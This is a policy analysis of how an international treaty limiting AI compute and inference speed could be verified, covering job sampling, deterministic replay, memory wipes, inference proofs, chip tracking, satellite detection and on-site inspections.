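Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography for states that want to cheat without leaving the treaty. Under this rule, cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain.

The chance of detection depends heavily on what counts as a job. AISI's 32-step network attack took models at least 30 million tokens. If an agent spread that many tokens over 1,818 falsely declared jobs of 16,500 tokens each, a one-in-a-thousand sample of jobs would have an 84% chance of catching it. If all 30 million tokens counted as one job, the chance would be 0.1%. Cankaya therefore suggests sampling individual passes through the model. At one token per pass, the attack takes 30 million passes, and even a sample of one pass in a million would almost certainly include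 at least one of them.

For a large fleet, the verifier's confidence depends on the number of jobs checked rather than the share. If 3,000 checks all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of jobs are false, whether the fleet has 2,000 chips or 200,000. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips handle about 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1% is about 17 million requests. That would be far too many for a treaty meant to prevent even one answer about a weapon, but it hardly matters for a limit on throughput, because it amounts to the work of about 200 chips.

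These figures assume that a check always recognises a false job. If it recognises only half of them, the 63% in the table drops to 39%. Equipment faults can also make honest jobs fail the check. With 11,000 checks a day, a fault that affects one honest job in 10,000 would cause about one false alarm a day. If the verifier treated every alarm as a breach, the treaty would soon collapse, but if it dismissed them all, a cheat could blame violations on faulty equipment. Cankaya wants both sides to measure the usual error rate in advance and agree on how to investigate alarms.

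### Making a run repeatable

Replay works only if an honestly reported job gives the same result when it is rerun, and ordinary AI services don't guarantee this. Chips round their intermediate results, so the order of additions can change the total. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101.

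The order can change with the software and with the number of conversations in the batch. When two possible next tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can determine which one the model picks. One changed token changes everything the model writes after it (Solberg 2026, *Sable*).

One solution is to record whatever affects the rounding. Cankaya lists the type of chip, the exact weights, the way the model is divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the operator has to log one extra number per pass. The operator must also avoid calculations whose result depends on which part of the chip finishes first. The audit room can then imitate the original rounding, even on different hardware.

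Cankaya argues that this needn't slow the service down. He has demonstrated it with a 4-billion-weight model, using software he hasn't optimised for speed. The extra computing happens in the audit room, where it is easier to accommodate. If the room replays one request in 1.6 million, and the imitation takes 1,000 times as much computing as the original run, the replays add about 0.06% to the total computing.

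Another solution is to run the model on whole numbers, which have the same sum whatever order they are added in. Solberg built such a version of Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model with 32 billion weights, and compared it with a conventional 8-bit version on the same chip.

| Measurement | Whole-number version | Conventional 8-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Writing speed, one stream | 27.5 tokens per second | 25.3 |
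| Writing speed, 32 streams together | 428.5 | 542.0 |
| 32 streams, including the time to read prompts of 4,096 tokens | 212.9 | 365.7 |

A single stream lost no output, but the busy service lost 42% once the time spent reading prompts was included. Solberg attributes much of the gap to software that reads prompts less efficiently, so better engineering may narrow it. The model's most likely next token also differed from that of the original 16-bit model at 14% of positions in a test text. Companies would therefore have to serve a slightly different product under a treaty that required whole-number arithmetic.

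The verifier could also accept results that match only approximately. *TOPLOC* stores a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens, and in its tests it always detected a changed model, prompt or precision, even when the check ran on a different type of chip. For the 72-chip rack that writes 720,000 tokens per second, the fingerprints would come to about 5.8 MB/s, four times as much as the compressed text. This is manageable because they can stay in the building. For a speed limit, though, exact replay is better, because the small rounding differences that *TOPLOC* ignores contain information about the batch size.

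### What replay can establish about speed

A replay in the audit room shows what a job computed, but not when. It would give the same answer whether the original job took a second or an hour.

The timing has to come from the taps, but Cankaya limits what they report. The taps don't send timestamps, because a malicious tap could hide secrets in the last digits. Instead, the operator and the verifier each record when a hash arrives. The operator's equipment may also hold hashes back and release them in batches or after random delays, also to prevent leaks.

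Even so, combining the arrival times with a replay gives a much better estimate than traffic alone:

average speed of a stream ≥ tokens in the replay ÷ time between question and answer

In the earlier example of a model with hidden reasoning, counting only the visible answer gave an estimate of 3 tokens per second. The replay includes the reasoning, so the estimate rises to the true figure of 100. If the system delayed the hashes by up to a second, the error over the 165-second response would be less than 1%. But a 500-token answer at 1,500 tokens per second takes only a third of a second, so the same delay would make its speed impossible to measure.

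The result is still only a minimum, because the job may have waited in a queue or the answer may have been ready before it left.

The batch size could provide the missing maximum. Cankaya thinks that exact replay can confirm it from the rounding, along with the way the model was divided among chips. For a dense model:

speed per stream ≤ combined FLOP/s of the chips ÷ (2 × weights × batch size)

If one H100 runs the 70-billion-weight model in 16-bit arithmetic and the replay confirms a batch of 296 conversations, none of them can have run faster than about 24 tokens per second. With the model spread over eight H100s, the maximum for the same batch is 191 tokens per second. Showing that no conversation exceeded human pace, 7 tokens per second, would require batches of at least 1,010 on a single H100.

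This is one of the few ways to get an upper limit on speed per stream without trusting a counter inside the chip. It would work best for slow, crowded services. An honest operator with few customers would have small batches and couldn't prove its speed this way. The verifier would also have to replay whole batches, or at least check that the other conversations in them were real. Nobody has yet shown that the batch size can be reliably inferred from the rounding when a rival state is trying to disguise it.

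### Work that sends nothing out

Sampling tests only the work that appears in the records. A pod could also do work that isn't in the manifest and hardly shows up in its traffic, such as training a small model and keeping the result in memory.

Cankaya proposes detecting extra computation through resource accounting. The verifier works out how much memory, memory bandwidth and arithmetic the declared jobs needed, and compares this with the chips' capacity. Suppose the declared jobs on an H100 are 50 conversations at 24 tokens per second each, again with the 70-billion-weight model. They would use half the chip's memory bandwidth and 17% of its arithmetic capacity, leaving roughly half the chip's time unexplained.

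Unexplained capacity, even half of the total, is not evidence of cheating. Chips may have sat idle while customers slept, and they lose time waiting for each other. The eight-chip B200 server in the first section reached at most a third of its memory ceiling, so a verifier who used the theoretical ceiling would count two-thirds of its capacity as unexplained even when it was running at its fastest. The verifier needs to measure what each type of machine achieves in practice, and then has to assume that the operator hasn't secretly found better software.

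For a throughput cap, the cautious approach is to count unexplained capacity as used:

throughput ≤ declared work + unexplained capacity

If the combined rating of a site's chips is below the cap, counting them is enough and the records add little. The records matter when a site has more chips than the cap allows at full speed. A site with 202,000 H100-equivalents, twice Aguirre's cap, would have to show that half its capacity was idle. Replaying its declared jobs could confirm that they were reported accurately, but not that the site ran nothing else.

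Compartmentalisation could make the accounting easier. The operator would divide its work into jobs that each start from a clean state, with fixed limits on how much data goes in, how much comes out and how much computation happens in between. The verifier could then cap the total by counting jobs:

throughput ≤ jobs started per second × maximum computation per job

Suppose the limit is 10^16 FLOP per job, enough for 50,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters. A site that starts no more than 10,000 jobs per second then stays within 10^20 FLOP/s. The treaty could also limit the speed of each stream by setting a minimum job duration. If a 50,000-token job must take at least 500 seconds to return its answer, its average speed can't exceed 100 tokens per second. All the tokens could still be generated in the first minute, but the next job couldn't use them until the 500 seconds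 had passed.

This kind of rule would work better for agents than a limit on visible text, because it covers everything that happens inside a job. It wouldn't prevent long projects, since an agent can leave notes for the next job and notes take up little space.

Enforcing the limit on computation is the difficult part. An H100 needs about ten seconds at its rated speed to perform 10^16 operations, so a verifier could enforce the limit by stopping each job after ten seconds, without trusting the chip. But if the next job starts immediately, the chip still runs at full speed all day. The limit reduces throughput only if there are gaps between jobs, and someone has to make sure the chip does nothing useful during them.

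### Wiping the memory

A verifier can clear a machine's memory with a memory wipe, in which the machine loads random data until there is no room for anything else. The verifier then requests randomly chosen pieces of the data and times the replies. If the machine has kept a hidden model, some of the random data won't fit in memory, and the machine will have to fetch or recreate the missing pieces, which delays its replies.

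According to Cankaya, reading from working memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, compared with 1 to 2 microseconds for fetching data from another server and 3 to 6 for reading from a very fast disk. These differences are large enough to measure, but only with a probe close to the machine. As far as he knows, nobody has yet shown, using measurements from the network, that a reply came from one server's memory and not another's. Disconnecting the machine during the test would avoid the problem.

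Cankaya estimates that wiping a whole pod would take tens of minutes for its working memory and several hours for its built-in disks. Amodo has run first experiments, which he describes as early-stage. A weekly full wipe would take up 0.3% of a machine's running time if it lasted half an hour, and 14% if it lasted a day. Even a half-hour wipe is much too slow to separate ten-second jobs, so compartments that rely on wipes would have to last for hours or days.

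A wipe doesn't measure speed. It limits how much hidden work can build up:

hidden computation ≤ unexplained FLOP/s × time since the last wipe

A rack of 72 H100s with half its capacity unexplained could perform 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP of hidden work in a week. That is more than the 10^22 FLOP at which MIRI's draft agreement requires approval for a training run, but only about 2% of the amount it bans. With daily wipes, the maximum would be 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, below both limits. The verifier would still not know whether the rack had worked steadily or had run at full speed for a few hours.

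The calculation assumes that the rack can't save its hidden results elsewhere before the wipe. The tap covers the network link, but a machine can also leak data through radio signals or its power supply. Cankaya thinks jammers and filters could keep such leaks below a few thousand bits per second, and that this is much more realistic than stopping them completely. At 1,000 bits per second, copying out a 70-gigabyte model would take almost 18 years. But the same leak could carry about 62 tokens of compressed text per second, enough for one hidden agent to report its findings continuously. So the defence is very good at preventing hidden training but poor at preventing a small amount of hidden inference.

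### Zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography might remove the need for a room that two rival states both trust, which is difficult to build. To use a zero-knowledge proof, the operator first publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights, called a commitment. It can then prove that an answer came from those weights without revealing them. This is Cankaya's plan B, in case the proofs come to require little enough computation.

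Proofs of inference now take much less computation than they used to. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports that it processes about 110 tokens per second on one H100. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor with 24 threads can check it in about 17 seconds.

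An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). The table also includes zkLLM, an older system whose speed Cankaya reports, and Solberg's system, Sable. The models and chips differ, so the table gives only a rough idea of progress.

| System | Model | Tokens processed per second of proving |
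|---|---|---|
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 |
| zkLLM | Llama, 13 billion weights | 2.6 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 110 |

FlashProve takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model without proofs, or about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The baseline is vLLM, a common program for serving models, processing the same texts on eight H100s. Multiplying FlashProve's 110 tokens per second per chip by these ratios gives about 7,900 to 10,300 for vLLM.

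The tokens counted here are all those the model processed, most of which it only had to read. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, explains that by default a FlashProve proof covers a single new token, the one the model rated most likely after a text of 1,024 tokens. At 110 tokens per second, proving that one token takes 9.3 seconds of chip time, so proving a 500-token answer one token at a time would take about 78 minutes. An optional setting checks every token of a stored answer, but it applies a looser test than whether each token was the one the model rated most likely. It therefore doesn't follow that a company could prove everything its model writes with 72 times the usual computation.

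Random checks take much less computation. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips running zkLLM could produce 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests were false. One H100 running FlashProve could produce about 9,300 proofs a day, so a single chip now offers nearly the same assurance, at least for short texts.

FlashProve's main limitation is that it handles at most 1,024 tokens, while the reasoning model in the earlier example writes sixteen times as many for one answer. It also works only with mixture-of-experts models, and its proof covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely token. Most companies serve their models with ordinary arithmetic or let them choose tokens partly at random, so their answers may differ from what the proof covers. According to Infobae, Anthropic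 also warns that the time it takes to generate a proof could reveal information about the model's weights.

Sable covers more of what a service does. It handles up to 16,384 tokens, proves every token of a reply and can include random word choice. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model in Solberg's own software. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal the weights. No company would accept that for a secret model, though it is fine for one that anyone can download.

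ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* suggests that regulators could use such proofs to check that a company serves only approved models. Companies also have reason to want them, because the proofs can expose tampering by insiders, as *AViD Workshop 2026* points out. Neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy FlashProve, according to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*.

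Even a perfect proof of this kind would leave most of the problem of verifying a speed limit unsolved. The operator can produce the proof days after the answer, and the mathematics is the same however fast the model ran. The proof also doesn't show the batch size or the type of chip, so it contains less evidence about speed than an exact replay. It doesn't cover jobs that the operator left out of its records either. Proofs could replace the audit room, but the verifier would still need the taps, the accounting and probably the wipes.

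Some lighter methods are better suited to timing checks. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to all the intermediate results of a run and later opens a few that the verifier picks. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of a model with 7 billion weights. An operator could send the commitment as soon as each job ended, which would establish the latest time the work could have finished. The guarantee is weaker, because it rests partly on assumptions about how models behave instead of on cryptography alone.

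*Maverick* (2026), a different system despite its name, has the customer's computer check the server's calculations while the model generates text. A verifier's device in that position could time every token as it appeared. But it would have to take part in every stream it timed, and it could not observe any others.

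## Computing outside the inspected data centres

Replays, counters and proofs cover only the machines that the verifier knows about. A state could pass every check at its declared data centres and run AI as fast as it liked somewhere else. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) split enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks: preventing violations inside monitored buildings, making sure that new chips go to those buildings, and finding chips that are already elsewhere. They reviewed eight published proposals and found that most of the effort goes into the monitored buildings. Yet they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing.

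### Following chips from the factory

Chips are easiest to track when they are new, because very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a controlled building. In the worst case, governments could halt production. A secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible today, because the plant would be too large and complex.

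Some of this paperwork already exists. According to Astral Codex Ten, when the United States allowed some chip sales to China in January 2026, it adopted rules that require chipmakers to check who their customers are and who those customers sell to. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggests that companies notify the government whenever a controlled chip is exported or changes owner. It also suggests software that would let an owner prove a chip is not in China.

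With complete records, an inspector can draw up a balance:

missing chips = chips produced − chips counted at declared sites − chips proven scrapped

The difference between the production records and the site counts is small compared with either total, so even a small percentage error in either matters. The world has about 20 million H100-equivalents. If the records and the counts could each be wrong by 0.5%, the combined error could reach 200,000. Public estimates are even rougher. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records a single correction in April that changed the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

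Inspectors could get around this by tracing individual chips. They would pick serial numbers at random from the factory's records and ask to see each chip. If 1.5% of chips are missing from the declared sites, checking 300 serial numbers gives a 99% chance of picking at least one missing chip. If only 0.1% are missing, checking 3,000 gives a 95% chance. But chips also break, and owners lose track of them, so the parties would have to agree on how many missing chips have an innocent explanation. The method also requires factory records that the verifier trusts, and an American verifier would need access to Chinese factories to trace chips made in China.

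Existing chips are a bigger problem because nobody tracked most of them. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data, in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips are traced to the company that owns them. Of the rest, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. The two expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Identifying a chip's owner also doesn't show which building the chip is in. Epoch AI's survey of large sites had located only 15% of the chips, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its public data covered 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputers.

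A government can lose track of smuggled chips even when it is trying to control them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations cover nearly 300,000 of them. The manufacturers' sales records include these chips but don't show where they ended up.

### What satellites and power records can find

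The clearest outside sign of a large data centre is its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large chillers, although the building may cover only 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with this much cooling is unusual enough to notice in satellite images. Smaller sites use more ordinary cooling equipment.

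| Size in H100-equivalents | Share of a 10^20 FLOP/s cap | What an observer would see | Data centres worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1% | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Between the figures above and below |
| 100 | 0.1% | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

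Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can detect most sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that detection gets much harder below that size. They note that this threshold comes from a single public analysis, whose image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the estimate assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest of these would be difficult to conceal.

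Aguirre's cap does reasonably well by this standard, because a single site would need about 101,000 H100-equivalents to exceed it. *A Narrow Path*, the ControlAI plan, sets a limit a tenth as high, at 10^19 FLOP/s. A site could exceed that limit with about 10,100 H100-equivalents, and a site of that size is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find.

Electricity records provide separate evidence, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cold stores, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The 137 cryptocurrency mines that the US government has identified have a combined capacity of about 10,300 megawatts, enough to power roughly ten million H100s at a kilowatt each. The verifier also needs power companies to cooperate, and their records don't include sites that generate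 their own electricity. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but only where the inspected state lets them fly. Sensors that detect vibration from cooling machinery have to be placed near the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a site but can't be used to search a whole country.

Satellites can also help monitor publicly known sites. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats them as an independent check because public information about data centres is often incomplete. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

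Informants can reveal secret sites that satellites miss. A secret site needs builders, technicians and suppliers, and any of them might talk to a foreign agency or an inspector if the treaty protects whistleblowers. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so this evidence is also scarcer there. Combining independent methods makes detection more likely. If satellites had a 60% chance of finding a given site and informants had a 50% chance, together they would have an 80% chance.

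### What the missing chips could do

Plan A's target of tracking 98.5% of chips would leave 1.5% untracked. The AI Futures Project also gives an 80% confidence interval for the share of the world's computing that would stay unmonitored, with an optimistic end of 0.1%.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, which implies a world stock of about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that the unit compares chips by their speed at 8 bits. The count is the same at 16 bits for chips that, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The token figures below assume a model with 100 billion active parameters and chips running at full utilisation.

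| Untracked chips | H100-equivalents | Rated FLOP/s | Multiple of the 10^20 cap | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the world stock | 20,000 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 0.2 | 99 million |
| 1.5% of the world stock | 300,000 | 3.0 × 10^20 | 3 | 1.5 billion |
| As many as were smuggled into China (median) | 660,000 | 6.5 × 10^20 | 6.5 | 3.3 billion |
| Koopmanschap and Barten's unaccounted chips | 1,000,000 | 9.9 × 10^20 | 10 | 5 billion |

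On the optimistic estimate, all the hidden chips working as one system would reach only a fifth of Aguirre's cap. Their owner would have violated the duty to declare them but not the speed limit. If 1.5% of the world's chips were hidden, a system built from them could run at three times the cap.

AISI's rule equates a billion tokens with a week of skilled work. By that rule, on tasks the model can do, 20,000 H100-equivalents could do the work of about 60,000 people, and 300,000 H100-equivalents could do the work of about 900,000. At 15% utilisation, they could do the work of about 9,000 and 135,000 people. Even 9,000 is more people than any AI company employs, so a limit on total AI labour would need better tracking than a limit on the speed of one system.

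Percentages can also mislead as the stock of chips grows. If the stock grew to 100 million H100-equivalents, 0.1% of it would be 100,000, enough to reach the cap. But if every new chip went to a declared site, the number of hidden chips would stay the same or shrink as they wore out, and their share of the stock would fall. A verifier of a rate cap should therefore try to establish the number of missing chips rather than their share.

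### Why inference is easier to disperse than training

Ordinary training moves so much data between chips that it favours one big site with very fast links. Copies of a running model can cooperate by exchanging text, so 300,000 chips spread over many small sites would be nearly as useful for running agents as 300,000 in one place, and much harder to see from above.

Training at scattered sites is possible, but the largest successful decentralised run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten, and it used proper AI chips. So a search that finds only large sites protects much better against secret training than against secret inference.

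However, dispersal also increases a cheating state's risk of discovery, because every additional site needs staff, power and deliveries that could reveal it. If each of 300 sites had a 1% chance of being found in a given year, independently of the others, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would be found. That would expose the violation, even if the others kept running.

Consumer graphics chips further widen the gap between training and inference. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. Epoch AI's *Methodology* leaves gaming chips out of the world total but notes that some AI practitioners use them. A high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, reads about a trillion bytes per second and does 16-bit arithmetic at about a sixth of an H100's rate. It can run an 8-billion-weight model at up to 125 tokens per second, as fast as many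 commercial services, but its memory can't hold a 70-billion-weight model at one byte per weight.

On paper, 600,000 of these cards would match Aguirre's cap. They couldn't practically train a frontier model, and linking them to run one would be slow, but together they could run a great many small agents. A treaty would have to either register household computers or leave this kind of inference unlimited. Leaving it unlimited seems acceptable as long as small models are not dangerous, but becomes less so as they improve. Plan A assumes a window of about ten years before untrackable computing becomes feasible, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A*. Astral Codex Ten expects that, at current growth rates, it will be the mid-2030s when consumer hardware reaches the doubling at which Plan A might restrict it.

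### Three inspections or seven

Remote evidence will leave some buildings in doubt, and inspectors will have to visit them. The number of visits allowed each year was one of the disputes that sank a proposed US-Soviet ban on all nuclear tests, as Mark Daley recounts in an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks. The treaty needed inspectors because seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven.

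Daley regards both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept. Neither came from a technical expert. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty that the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

Seven inspections a year can be much more likely than three to find hidden chips. Suppose remote evidence narrows the search to 50 suspicious buildings in a country, one of which contains hidden chips, and inspectors choose among them at random without revisiting any. With three inspections a year, they have a 6% chance of finding the chips in the first year and a 30% chance over five years. With seven, the chances rise to 14% and 70%. Good intelligence about where to look would raise these chances, and moving the chips between visits would lower them.

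Daley argues that the conflict between assurance and secrecy in AI is self-reinforcing. To be more certain, a verifier needs more data, which may expose valuable secrets. If the inspected state limits the data, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the treaty use it to demand more assurance. Better analysis doesn't end the cycle, because software that can spot a forbidden training run in a set of readings can also use them to estimate how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. A state also has to consider what future AI systems might learn from data that its rival has stored.

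The scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with fermenters. A silo is large and immobile and has one use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of unrelated commercial secrets. A big data centre is as visible as a silo, but its chips can serve customers, researchers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces in the same week.

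Daley's example is an agreement to declare large training runs in advance, which he considers easier to reach than a cap. A speed limit would probably make the conflict worse because it applies every hour, whereas large training runs are rare. The readings would show when a site was busy, which would be sensitive information during a military crisis. Daley also warns that monitoring suits only states that fear surprise. A state that expects a small lead to become a permanent advantage has little reason to let inspectors in.

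Citizens also have an interest in secrecy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A's network taps would make it technically trivial for governments to read almost everything people ask AI systems. Under the plan's caps, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve consumers with a full guarantee that nobody keeps their conversations. One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work with a much larger protected share, and that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives.

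### Asking for less information

The usual answer to Daley's problem is to design checks that reveal only whether a state is complying, which he calls "filterability". The inspected side should be able to confirm what the verifier collected and kept, instead of relying on a promise to ignore the rest. Daley thinks it is still conjecture whether this can work against a hostile state.

Harack and colleagues are more optimistic, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions. One of their schemes would install single-purpose verification devices in data centres. Cankaya's audit-room design largely resolves the concern about taps, provided governments choose it over a design that gives them the plain text.

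Similar methods could protect a register of chips. A state could hand over an encrypted list of all its chips and their locations, then decrypt only the entries that inspectors choose. The rival would learn where a few thousand chips are, but not where the rest are. Because the state would already have committed to the list, it couldn't change an entry after learning which ones the inspectors want.

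Inspectors can verify the list's entries by sampling them, but this won't reveal hidden chips that were never listed. To test whether the list is complete, they have to start from outside evidence, such as factory serial numbers or a suspicious building. Privacy-preserving devices work well inside declared sites but don't help much with a building whose owner denies that it contains any chips, so inspectors still have to enter it. Their visit could be limited to establishing whether AI chips are present, without examining what the chips compute.

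### Human inspectors and switched-off machines

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes a method that needs no new devices but reveals more about the companies inspected. The United States and China would place human inspectors inside each other's AI companies. The inspectors would have physical access to the sites and could read internal messages, work logs, code and chip records, most of which the companies already collect. They could check whether a data centre can only run inference, whether its off-switches work, and how long agents operate without supervision.

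People with this much access to an inspected site could probably check a speed limit there too, by comparing the operator's records with the machines. To rule out large projects elsewhere, Choussat and Khoja would compare chipmakers' production and sales records with the declared computing, and use satellite images and electricity data as a further precaution. They expect this to give high confidence that there are no such projects. The smuggling estimates suggest that this would take more work than Choussat and Khoja imply, at least for chips already sold.

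They answer the secrecy objection by arguing that rival states can steal the companies' secrets anyway. That may be true of training methods, but the argument is less persuasive for data centres that also do military work, because governments often refuse to hand over information even when they suspect the other side already has it.

If no monitoring gives enough confidence, operators can switch the machines off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown a reliable last resort, because once the chips are in controlled buildings, the operator can cut power to a whole site from a single point. A shutdown is also far easier to check than a partial speed limit. Once shut down, a site that normally draws 100 megawatts should draw almost no power and give off almost no heat, so even an imprecise meter would be enough. When the site is running, a draw of 100 megawatts is consistent with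 anything from a few million to a few billion tokens per second. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar distinction, and considers it feasible to monitor a halt in AI chip production but more difficult to check what running chips are doing.

The cost would include 20 million H100-equivalents, worth about $600 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, although newer chips provide the same capacity for less. Every service that depends on that capacity would also stop.

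A partial shutdown would be cheaper and could enforce a throughput cap without counters. A site with 202,000 H100s, twice what Aguirre's cap allows, could disconnect half its racks and let inspectors seal them. At 1,400 watts per chip, its maximum power draw would fall from about 283 to 141 megawatts, and inspectors could see that the sealed racks were cold. The operator would lose its spare capacity for busy hours, but each remaining stream could run as fast as before.

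Shutting down the declared machines also makes hidden ones more valuable. While 20 million H100-equivalents are running openly, 20,000 hidden ones are a thousandth of the world's AI computing, but after a complete shutdown they would be all of it. Their owner would have trouble replacing them if chip factories had stopped too. Inspectors would have a simpler job, because any running AI chip would be a violation, whatever its speed.

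## Telling a breach from ordinary progress in computing

If an inspected data centre generates three times as many tokens per second as it did a year ago, its owner may have brought in undeclared machines, or may only have installed better software, which AI companies do routinely. A verifier has to distinguish the two, and the treaty's drafters have to decide whether the owner may keep a gain that came from software.

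### What makes output faster

An H100 running a 70-billion-parameter model has a ceiling of 48 tokens per second for one stream and 7,070 for all streams together. Each row of the table shows both ceilings after a single change.

| Change | One stream | Whole chip | Rated 16-bit FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 7,070 | 990 trillion |
| Arithmetic units twice as fast | 48 | 14,100 | doubles |
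| Memory as fast as the newer H200's | 69 | 7,070 | same |
| Weights stored at 4 bits instead of 8 | 96 | 7,070 | same |
| Arithmetic at 8 bits instead of 16 | 48 | 14,100 | same |
| A model half the size | 96 | 14,100 | same |
| Speculative decoding | 134 | 4,600 | same |

A register of rated FLOP/s would reveal a chip upgrade only if the new chip had faster arithmetic units. It would miss an upgrade from the H100 to the H200. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists the H200 at 989.5 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, practically the same as the H100, but its memory delivers 4.8 trillion bytes per second, 43% more. An inspector would have to check the type of chip as well as its rating.

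The chip's counters reveal lower precision and smaller models, because each token takes fewer bytes, fewer operations or both. Replaying a sample of jobs would also reveal these changes, since neither gives exactly the same results as before.

Speculative decoding is harder to notice because it can leave the text unchanged. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. If the small model drafts k tokens and each has a chance a of passing, independently of the others, then:

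average tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

If four tokens are drafted and each has an 80% chance of being accepted, a pass produces 3.4 tokens on average. The table assumes that a small model with 3.5 billion weights drafts them, which adds a fifth to the bytes the chip reads. The stream therefore runs 2.8 times as fast. Rejected drafts waste arithmetic, which doesn't matter while the arithmetic units are idle but lowers total throughput when the chip is full.

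This can mislead a verifier who relies on counters. Using the formulas for ordinary decoding, the verifier would conclude that the chip was serving about four streams at 48 tokens per second each, when it was actually serving one stream at 134. If the treaty limited each stream to 100, the chip would appear to comply.

Better scheduling brings the chip closer to both ceilings without changing them. If utilisation rises from 15% to 30%, total output doubles from 1,060 to 2,120 tokens per second, and the reading on the operations counter also doubles. Software can also speed up single streams, as it did by a factor of 3.6 in the SemiAnalysis tests of GLM-5.

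### Separating the causes

For a whole site, the verifier can split output into quantities to check separately:

tokens per second = chips × rated FLOP/s per chip × utilisation ÷ FLOP per token

Inspectors can count the chips, test their rating, read utilisation from counters and estimate FLOP per token from a replay. Suppose a site's output has tripled and the operator has replaced each GB300 chip with a Vera Rubin chip. In Nvidia's test results for DeepSeek-R1, the newer chip produced 1.74 times as many tokens per second, which leaves a factor of 1.72 to explain.

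The inspector can pick a few machines at random and have them run the declared model with the declared software. If they reproduce the extra 1.72, the software explains it. If they don't, the additional tokens came from other chips or the operator has misdescribed the work. Electricity use is a second check, because hidden chips on the site need power, whereas running a smaller model on the same chips takes hardly any more.

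An efficiency gain that the operator does not disclose is more worrying, because the site appears no faster. If new software does the declared work with a third of the computation, the operator can match last year's output and have two-thirds of the chips free. A verifier still using last year's figures would think the site was fully occupied. The inspectorate therefore needs engineers who follow the field closely enough to estimate how much computation the best software would need for the declared work.

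### How quickly computing improves

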